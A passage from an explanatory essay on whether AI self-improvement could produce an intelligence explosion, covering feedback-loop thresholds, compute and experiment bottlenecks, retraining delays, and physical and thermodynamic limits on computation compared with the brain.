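The condition that r must exceed 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, economists led by a researcher at METR, asked whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. In their model, more research effort improves the software, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort.

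They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their inputs were:

- Returns to research of 1. They estimate that software efficiency has been tripling every year, and that numbers of staff and chips have also been roughly tripling, so the ratio of the growth rates is 1. This is the r of the research equation.
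- A capability response of 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On this estimate, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- An unknown response of research effort to capability. They found almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

Each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would be self-sustaining at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made the company's research at least 15% more productive.

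They compared this with experience over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that the earlier model gave engineers no clear speed-up. For the later date they used a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

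Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger. Its strength was a little under 0.6 on their measure and would have to nearly double. Naam estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times as strong.

The fourfold figure probably overstates the loop's strength. The paper acknowledges that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Also, workers who finish tasks four times as fast don't make the laboratory four times as productive, because research also needs compute. METR has since made its own estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

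Other inputs could move the verdict in either direction. The paper's own review of the evidence lists several estimates of how fast AI software has been improving. If research effort triples each year, they imply very different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
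| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding with AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster, the same progress would imply a lower r, and so a higher threshold.

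The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the most recent models may have contributed most of it. If the gain had reached twofold after 12 points and fourfold after 16, the average would still be 9%, but the rate over the last four points would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the latest models. The paper does not rule out that self-sustaining acceleration is near.

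In the same framework, the loop's strength is r multiplied by the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. Today that percentage is somewhere below 0.6, if the fourfold figure is an overestimate. Once AI did all the research using a fixed stock of chips, the percentage would be at least 1, because more efficient software would let the same chips run proportionately more AI researchers. Full automation could therefore take the loop past the threshold without any change in r, provided r was above 1 and compute for experiments didn't hold the researchers back.

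### Growth spurts and delays

A loop can pass the threshold and then fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the total compute falls by just under half. They think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of research than others, and especially good at those where it can easily check whether a change has worked.

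Because the loop needs only better algorithms, an acceleration could also be confined mostly to tasks that a computer can check, as Narayanan expects. But the calculation holds compute fixed, which leaves out a slower loop in which revenue from better AI buys more chips. Including that loop would make self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, though not quickly.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches essentially the same threshold through the mathematics of delayed feedback. He compares how much a small improvement helps later research with how much harder it leaves the remaining problems. The ratio is a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

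His parameters are illustrative, so the paper can't show which side of the threshold AI is on. It also assumes that each research paradigm has a ceiling, so every explosion in the model eventually ends. But the threshold follows from standard mathematics, and two of its consequences are useful here.

More chips and staff speed up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model they don't change the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, since a company might just be spending a lot. Extra spending also can't overcome the delay before an improvement comes back as better research. If that delay is six months and the reproduction number is 1.2, the extra progress can't double faster than about every 23 months. With a reproduction number of 2, the limit is six months.

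Companies that learn from each other can also pass the threshold together when neither would alone. Suppose a small gain at either of two companies produces a further gain 0.6 times as large in its own research and 0.5 times as large at its rival. Alone, each company falls short of the 1 needed for its loop to sustain itself. But if both make equal gains, each gets back 0.6 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's, a total of 1.1. A calculation for one company could miss this. If companies kept their AI researchers' discoveries secret to protect their own leads, they could also slow the whole industry's acceleration.

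## How far compute, experiments and unautomated work limit the speed

A returns parameter above 1 makes research speed up only if a lab can find useful work for its growing number of automated researchers. These researchers need chips for their experiments, and they may have to wait for people to do the work that AI still can't. Some steps, such as training a large model, take months no matter how many researchers the lab has.

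### Researchers and chips

Economists use a production function to describe how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* applies a standard one to AI research:

research output = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
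- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ% more compute per researcher.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows the factor by which research output grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, starting from equal amounts of each and with γ at 0.5.

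| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is 1 or more, enough researchers can produce any amount of research on the same chips. If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, however many researchers there are. That ceiling rises very steeply as σ approaches 1, so a compute bottleneck can limit the speed-up to twofold or to several-hundredfold.

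The condition for accelerating progress also depends on the elasticity. When σ is above 1, progress accelerates if r is above 1, as before. When σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. When σ is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating unless new ideas get easier to find, and in that case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. A low σ would still allow a one-off jump in speed when AI researchers arrived.

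### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the way AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as prices changed. They had 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period.

In the baseline version, K is computing power. The companies responded to cheaper computing by using far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

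Their other version replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning training runs as large as those behind the company's biggest models. A company with ten times as much research compute can run no more of these experiments than before if its biggest model also takes ten times as much compute to train. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

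The results conflict because computing got cheaper relative to wages while each near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute throughout the period. If researchers need computing power, that share grew as compute got cheaper, which suggests compute is a good replacement for staff. But if they need near-frontier experiments, the share grew even though experiments were getting more expensive, so it looks like companies couldn't do without them.

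Better algorithms don't remove the limit on near-frontier experiments. They let a laboratory learn more from the same compute, but they also improve the frontier model by the same proportion, so experiments must use more capable models to stay near the frontier.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold from the baseline. The data also come from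 companies with human researchers, and nobody has yet observed a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers per chip.

### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

The pessimistic estimate matters only if experiments have to grow with the frontier model, and Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether they do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and they could get better at it. If a laboratory could learn as much from a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute, it could run a thousand times as many experiments. That would still be a one-off gain, so to keep progress accelerating with σ below 1, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each unit of compute.

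As Chan and colleagues do, the essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses the loss a laboratory would suffer with fewer researchers to infer what it would gain from a very large number of AI researchers. But the production function shows that the two effects can differ greatly. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting the number of researchers to a tenth reduces output by 82%, so progress slows more than fivefold, while multiplying the number by ten raises output by 82%, so the speed of progress less than doubles.

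Thought experiments and spending records can't settle how much these constraints would slow self-improving AI, and Anson Ho and Whitfill called for experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much compute a good choice of experiments saves. The AI being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every run. There were eight research problems, such as choosing training data, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100. At least two human experts also tried each problem, and the best human attempt was the benchmark. An AI that matched that attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 had a multiplier of 2.

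Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to doing the expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17 hours. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also came close to testing directly whether more thinking can replace compute. They set up a version of Claude Opus 5 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It was about 1.4 times as efficient with compute as the ordinary version and cost 53% more in total, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no efficiency gain. More thinking probably replaces some compute, at least on small problems.

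The problems suited AI well, because scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes and the AI always had a clear number to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts in the comparison still knew the method, so this overstates the AI's disadvantage, and four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' solutions did either. Final scores have doubled about every 15 months, much more slowly than the multiplier, so AI's speed in matching the experts' results has improved faster than its ability to surpass them.

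Even a perfect score on these problems wouldn't settle Whitfill and Wu's disagreement, because an experiment on one chip can't show whether its result would hold in a frontier model. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that the trend carries over when they apply it to forecasts, which they call naive extrapolations. When they apply it to the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's assumptions, better research taste alone sustains an explosion in 88% of simulations, up from 51%.

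They also added it to Cunningham and colleagues' model of the feedback loop. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop sustains itself across most of Cunningham and colleagues' range for the payoff from better researchers. If a third of the money still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

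### Work that people still have to do

Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks covers a job in which AI eliminates part of the work completely. More generally, if a share h of research time can't go any faster and AI makes everything else s times as fast, the whole goes

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. If h is a tenth, AI that works 10 times as fast as people speeds up research 5.3 times. At 100 times human speed the gain is 9.2, and at 1,000 times it is 9.9, close to Thorstad's limit of ten. A hundredfold speed-up is possible only if the part that can't go faster is less than 1% of the work.

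This limit is fixed only while humans do the same share of the work, and AI keeps taking over more tasks. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI already performs, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform. Greater efficiency enlarges the AI workforce, but research is still delayed until people finish the remaining tasks. Greater capability reduces that delay but spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and the slower one eventually limits the speed of progress.

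With unlimited AI labour, research in Tadepalli's model could go at most

1 ÷ (human share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

times as fast as people could manage alone. His σ measures how easily one research task can make up for another, not how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 0, the laboratory needs every task in fixed proportions, and a human share of one tenth gives the same ceiling of ten as before. At his central value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370, because the laboratory can compensate for scarce human work by doing more of the automated work. It might run hundreds of extra experiments, for example, instead of asking its best researcher which one to run. However, the 0.61 comes from a model of the wider economy, and nobody has measured the figure for AI research.

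To estimate how quickly the human share shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. He assumes that AI takes over tasks from shortest to longest. From the 96 tasks in METR's test, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. A human share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two, which would raise the ceiling from 10 to 25 and then to about 60, even with σ at 0.

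For an explosion, he requires two versions of the returns parameter to be above 1, one for capability and one for efficiency. He estimates 3.45 for capability. For efficiency he estimates only 1.07, because each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient while the number of researchers has grown about 2.4-fold. Both estimates are uncertain, and either true value could be below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, and only the efficiency condition in 7%. He warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor.

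On these numbers, the cost of running AI on the tasks it can do is a bigger obstacle than the tasks it can't yet do. But published estimates of efficiency gains range from about 9% a year, counting only improvements that work equally well at any scale, to more than threefold a year.

The capability estimate is weaker than it looks because a task's length is a poor guide to some kinds of difficulty. Approving a large training run might take a manager ten minutes, but the company may want a person to do it long after AI can finish month-long coding projects. METR's test tasks also have answers that a computer or an expert can check, while decisions about what to research are harder to check. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so a laboratory could meet both of the model's conditions and still lack the chips to test its ideas.

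### Time that more researchers can't save

The research equation allows for duplicated effort through λ, but it still implies that a company could reach any speed by adding enough researchers. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would always make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

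Trammell proposes that at any moment there is a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use productively. Better tools can raise it. A good simulator would let the engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and Anthropic's agent teams let many AI agents work together on one project. He calls such tools parallelisation technology. The outcome then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

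- If it keeps pace with the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds, and an r above 1 leads to an explosion.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate indefinitely.

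Experiments limit the speed of AI research partly because some steps must happen in order. Each step of a training run starts from the weights that the last step produced, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't run the steps of a single experiment simultaneously. Suppose a researcher spends a day thinking and then a day waiting for an experiment. An AI that thinks nine times as fast finishes the cycle in 1.1 days instead of two, which is only 1.8 times as fast.

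The other reason is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they try different things and learn from each other's results. AI copies have an advantage because they can all start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share notes. Trammell thinks this could raise the ceiling a lot when AI takes over from people. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

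Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and he doesn't estimate where the ceiling is. He suggests finding it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Holding the period fixed matters because, in a longer test, progress would also slow as the problem got harder.

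Training is the clearest example of a delay that adding researchers can't remove. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow acceleration. He starts from a guess that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining it has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve training time instead of improving the model. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the fastest takeoffs most, proportionally. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, it raises the number to two.

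This estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while training a leading model still takes 100 days. The table shows how many months capability takes to reach infinity in his model, though a real system would hit some limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run lasts 30 days | First training run lasts 100 days |
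|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also assumes that software initially improves more than twice as fast as in the others, yet its time with retraining is still over three months. Even that may be too short, because the model assumes a company can keep training the same system and add each new algorithm as it arrives. Starting from scratch every time would presumably take longer. But the model also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools and cheaper ways to run the AI, which Davidson thinks could allow a very fast takeoff if they are large.

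### Whether one night could be enough

For an overnight takeoff, a laboratory would have to get through all of these steps, many times:

1. AI researchers think of an improvement and write the code. Fast ones might need only minutes.
2. They test it on small models. In Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, the experiments took up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt.
3. They check that it still works at a larger scale. The time needed depends on how well small experiments predict large ones.
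4. They obtain suitable training data. Beyond human level, AI can't rely on human examples and has to produce better data itself, which Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* expects to slow an explosion but not stop it.
5. They train the new model. For the largest models this can take three months or more.
6. They fine-tune it and test its abilities and safety. A company in a hurry could cut the tests short, but it would then be handing its research to a system it hadn't checked.
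7. They put it to work on the next improvement. Inside the company, this can happen almost immediately.

Going through the list once produces only one better model. Chalmers's route to superintelligence takes 49 generations, each 10% better than the last. Finishing in a twelve-hour night would leave less than 15 minutes per generation. Scoring a single solution could take most of that time, even on problems that Jaffe and Sherburn designed for quick results.

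Step 5 is the biggest obstacle. Shortening a 90-day training run to one hour through greater efficiency alone takes about 11 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, that would take about four years, and none of the gain would go toward making the model more capable. At ten times that rate, it would still take five months.

The alternative is to skip full training and keep improving the same model, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. The large-scale tests in step 3 would also have to go, so the AI would need to tell from tiny experiments which changes to keep. Nobody could stop to review the safety tests, and all the data and feedback would have to come from inside the computer.

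Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* recounts that AlphaZero, a narrow DeepMind system, mastered chess in four hours of training. It learned by playing against itself, and the rules of chess determined immediately and with certainty who had won. General research ability can't be measured as quickly or as surely, because the value of an idea may become clear only after a large experiment. People had also designed AlphaZero's learning algorithm, and mastering chess didn't enable it to design a better one.

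An overnight takeoff therefore requires a new learning method that needs very little compute, as Byrnes expects, and that works at full scale almost the first time anyone tries it. A takeoff lasting several months to a year could still include every step on the list if training runs became much shorter and small experiments still predicted the results of large ones well.

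## Is there an upper bound on intelligence per unit volume?

Even if AI researchers never ran out of ideas, physics would eventually stop them from getting more out of the same hardware. Some people conclude that an intelligence explosion is impossible. That conclusion needs three claims:

1. Physics limits how much computation a given volume can do.
2. That limits how intelligent anything in the volume can be.
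3. The limit is close enough to prevent an explosion.

Physicists broadly accept that there is a limit to how much computation a given volume can perform. This implies a limit on intelligence too, though it could be enormously high. Most of the disagreement is about how close that limit is.

### What physics allows in one litre

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out what a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could do if the laws of physics were the only obstacle. Its speed depends on its energy. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it, which gives

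maximum operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass (E = mc²), it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs proportionately slower.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, usually given as mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for one kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, but Lloyd's limit is only four times as high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's figure by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a factor of a billion for work done one step at a time.

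Memory has a limit too. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of radius R and energy E can hold:

maximum bits = 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2)

For Lloyd's computer this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, but only a black hole would reach it. Lloyd's estimate for the litre is about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and even that requires turning the whole computer into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees. Both formulas give higher values for more mass, so neither limits a volume by itself. Gravity sets that limit, since a litre containing more than about seven times the mass of the Earth would collapse into a black hole.

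Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It would hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

Heat would stop most computers long before that. Landauer's limit is the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of those 10⁴⁰ operations erased one bit, the litre would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

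Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, though, not to computing as such. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. Even a reversible computer makes errors, and removing them uses energy. Lloyd calculates that if his radiation-filled computer made one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

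The last limit is signal delay. Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit in Lloyd's most extreme computer could change billions of times. Its parts would have to work mostly on their own, so it would be much better at problems that divide into separate pieces than at long chains of reasoning.

### How the brain compares

The human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres and runs on about 20 watts. At 300 K, 20 watts would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at Landauer's limit. Common estimates of the brain's computing power are far lower:

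| System | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, common estimates | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations |
| 20 watts at Landauer's limit | 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ operations |
| One kilogram used entirely as energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations |

An operation can erase more than one bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding them erases about 16 bits. If the brain's operations are like this, it uses 40,000 to 400,000 times the minimum energy.

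Measurements of single neurons also suggest a large gap. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that one nerve impulse uses about 23 picojoules, enough energy for nearly 8 billion erasures. Even if the impulse reached 10,000 synapses (the connections between neurons), that would be almost 800,000 erasures per synapse.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) instead calculates that the brain's computing uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy. That result mostly reflects the paper's assumptions that the brain performs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is hundreds of times the common estimates, that each operation erases 128 bits, and that only 3 of the brain's watts go to computing.

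Physicists who have considered the question tend to expect a large gap between the brain and the theoretical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit and is probably very far from that limit. Jess Riedel gives a similar opinion in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020).

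### From computation to intelligence

A computer with a finite memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. On any test of intelligence, one of those programs must get the highest score. So a limit on computation in a litre implies a limit on intelligence there, but we can't tell from this argument how high that limit is or how to find the best program.

More computation also doesn't necessarily mean more intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society simulated on a computer. If the people and their surroundings all ran a thousand times as fast, they would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If only the people ran faster, they would have more time to think about each thing they observed. Their decisions should improve, but perhaps only up to a point, since there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a given amount of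 information. AI researchers waiting for experimental results would face the same possible limit.

Some tasks have an obvious ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a player who never loses can't get any better, however much computing power they have. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game would take far more computing power than anyone could build. A chess program can therefore keep improving for a very long time without reaching the ceiling.

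Hutter extends this to intelligence in general, using a measure that he developed with Shane Legg. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

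Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. It updates those probabilities after each observation, then chooses the action with the best expected long-term reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and its score is an upper bound that real systems can approach but never reach. Because AIXI's definition ignores hardware, it gives no limit per unit volume.

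Hutter says that, at face value, a maximum score would make an intelligence explosion impossible. But a small difference on a bounded scale can correspond to a large practical difference. Suppose one agent gets each step of a project right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their scores differ by less than one point out of 100. If the project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first agent succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%.

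How close people are to the upper bound matters more than whether one exists. Hutter doubts that we are near it, though he can't rule it out. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and sees no good reason why evolution should have stopped near the maximum.

He was more sceptical about an explosion on fixed hardware, which he called implausible even with better algorithms, though he gave no calculation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, estimates that algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Ten more years at that rate would bring a gain of about 59,000-fold on the same chips. Fixed hardware therefore looks much less restrictive than it did in 2012, although the gains may not continue.

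Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if AI systems can work in large groups. They also list limits that would apply however much computing power an AI had. It would have to wait for experiments that it couldn't simulate, such as those on living organisms. Its measurements would be imperfect, and moving matter would take time and energy. There are also mathematical questions that no program could answer.

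Other problems are solvable in principle but would take an impossible amount of computing in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate answers are often good enough. For example, finding the best fold for an arbitrary protein is intractable in standard models, yet AlphaFold predicts the structures of most natural proteins well. Genewein and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing.

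### The argument that the brain is already efficient

The comparison with Landauer's limit assumes ideal components that nobody knows how to build. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the brain with components he considers practical. He concludes that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the best possible for its size.

If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, engineers could match it and still have a millionfold improvement left to make. That might be two decades of hardware progress, which an intelligence explosion could compress into less time. If the brain is already close to the limit, as Cannell believes, AI that matched it would have little room left to improve. He therefore expects a slower takeoff.

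He gives three main reasons why practical components need much more energy than Landauer's minimum. A reliable switch needs about one electronvolt per bit, roughly 50 times the minimum, or random heat will flip it. A synapse multiplies signals by letting charged particles through, and it needs about 100,000 of them for 8-bit precision. Sending signals along ordinary wires also wastes energy, and he estimates that the brain's wiring alone needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.

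The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), argues that physics requires none of these losses. A switch can hold a lot of energy to keep its bit reliable and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Digital multiplication could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

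Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning computers that erase bits and lose energy in their wires, as today's chips do. He doubts that reversible computers will be practical soon, and thinks optical components are too bulky to replace most of the wiring inside a chip.

That concession means his argument is about engineering, but engineering limits still matter for a short takeoff, because an AI that took off in a week would have to use existing chips. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argued against this kind of takeoff, and Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain was about a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell gives a good reason not to expect a millionfold hardware gain overnight. His argument is much weaker against a takeoff lasting years, which would leave time to develop new kinds of hardware.

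Cannell's case for a limit on size has a similar problem. He calculates that shrinking the brain tenfold in each dimension, at the same power, would heat it to about 1,180 K. His formula applies to an object that loses heat only by radiation, but blood cools the brain, and air or liquid cools chips. In the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, one reader calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 10 by 10 centimetres could remove about 400 megawatts. Cannell replied to similar objections that smaller machines are harder to cool because they have less room for coolant. That is true, but 400 megawatts is 20 million times the brain's power, so a smaller machine could lose most of that cooling and still have plenty.

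Some evidence from biology also supports Cannell. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, human axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, may be at or near their smallest possible size. But that limit applies to brains made of neurons, and an AI doesn't have to be made of neurons.

### Efficient hardware and intelligent behaviour

Even if Cannell is right about energy, it is unclear why efficiency should limit intelligence. A chimpanzee's neurons work in much the same way as ours and presumably use energy about as efficiently. If both brains are near the efficiency limit for their size, that limit still allows the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and people.

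Efficient components can also run an inefficient method. A computer that has to find the sine of an angle in two steps needs a huge table of stored answers, but with 200 steps it can use a short formula and almost no memory. Neurons are slow, so a brain that has to recognise something in a tenth of a second has time for only a dozen or so steps in sequence. It could not use a method that needed a thousand steps, even if that method took far fewer operations in total. Cannell himself accepts that brains are very inefficient at some evolutionarily recent tasks, such as multiplying large numbers.

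AI also doesn't need to match the brain's efficiency before it matches human ability. A jet can burn far more energy than a bird and still be worth building because it is faster. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) finds that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI. The less efficient the first human-level AI is, the more room there is to improve it. If an AI matched a human researcher while using 2,000 watts, for example, getting down to the brain's 20 watts would let a company run 100 times as many on the same power.

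Electricity is cheap compared with skilled labour. A comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* makes this point about a machine that uses 1,000 times the brain's power. Such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Cannell estimates that a brain-like computer running 1,000 times as fast as a brain would use about 10 kilowatts and produce heat about as densely as a modern AI chip. At the same electricity price, it would do 1,000 hours of human thinking on about a dollar of electricity.

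Nobody has built such a computer, and Cannell argues that ordinary AI chips can't simply be used as one. He estimated that in 2021 a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 of them just to fit in memory. Those chips could then run 1,000 copies at roughly human speed, but not one copy 1,000 times as fast. On this view, more hardware would allow more AIs to run at once before it made each one think much faster. However, language models can already produce text about ten times as fast as people think in words, so an AI that needed a much smaller network than the brain could avoid part of this problem.

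### More litres

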